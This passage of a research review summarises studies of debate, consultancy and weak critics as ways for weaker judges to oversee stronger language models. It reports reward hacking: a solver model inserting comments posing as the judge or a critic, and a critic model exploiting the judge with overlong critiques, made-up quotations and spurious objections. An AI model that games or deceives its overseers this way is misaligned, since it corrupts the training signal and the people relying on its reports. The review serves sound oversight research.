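Hidden stories are a favourable test of debate, because the debaters can quote facts that the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares nine tasks, including some in maths and logic where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but where there was no hidden text, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped more when the models chose which answer to defend. Consultants were equally convincing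 whether they had chosen the right or the wrong answer, whereas the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices in debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Results were mixed for language models as judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

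The human judges improved but would still have provided a weak training signal, because a judge who is right 57.6% of the time gives less than 0.02 bits of information per verdict. Combining their judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. However, discussion could be harmful in panels of similar judges, where a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

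### Training models to win debates

In those experiments, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to debate, again about stories hidden from the judge. The model first imitated debates by humans and GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself and was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained further on human verdicts.

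Self-play in debate raised the model's win rate against its other versions from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant in the same way also made it more convincing but left the judge no more accurate. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words, while the consultant mostly repeated the same quotations.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that debate works because debaters can refute lies. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments for both answers from models that hadn't seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers.

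Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to debate without a hidden text. The model played both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, and also with a program that checked her final answers.

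| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checked the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the checker. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed high when she trained with Bob but declined after its peak when she trained alone. On her own, she learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and 60% of the way through training almost all her solutions contained them. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

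Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. With a less capable judge, he made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

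The critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In maths, researchers can measure whether debate helps by comparing the verdicts with the correct answers, but they can't do this for essays on housing policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that judges may find persuasive errors much harder to detect in subjects of that kind.

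### Weak critics for strong learners

A weak overseer might be more useful as a critic than as a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. The critic didn't have to solve the problem or decide whether an answer was right, because a suggestion to check a boundary case might be enough.

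With these critiques, the larger model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%, but its score on difficult science questions rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Some of the improvement may come from having a second try. With 16 attempts at each instruction, the larger model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of instructions without critiques and 90.8% with them. This success rate was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any.

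Jin and colleagues also trained larger models to give, without a critique, the answers they would have given with one. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The training used only critiques that had led to a correct revised answer, so it still required a way to check answers. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a strong model also improved by learning from a weaker model's revisions, but the critiques given to the weaker model included the correct answers. Neither experiment tested whether weak critics can train a stronger model when nobody can check the results.

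*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to do without the judge. Its method, SpyRL, turns open-ended tasks into adversarial games in which the players have different information and, as in Go, fixed rules decide the winner. A player is supposed to be able to win only by being good at the original task, but if a player finds another way to win, training will reward that too.
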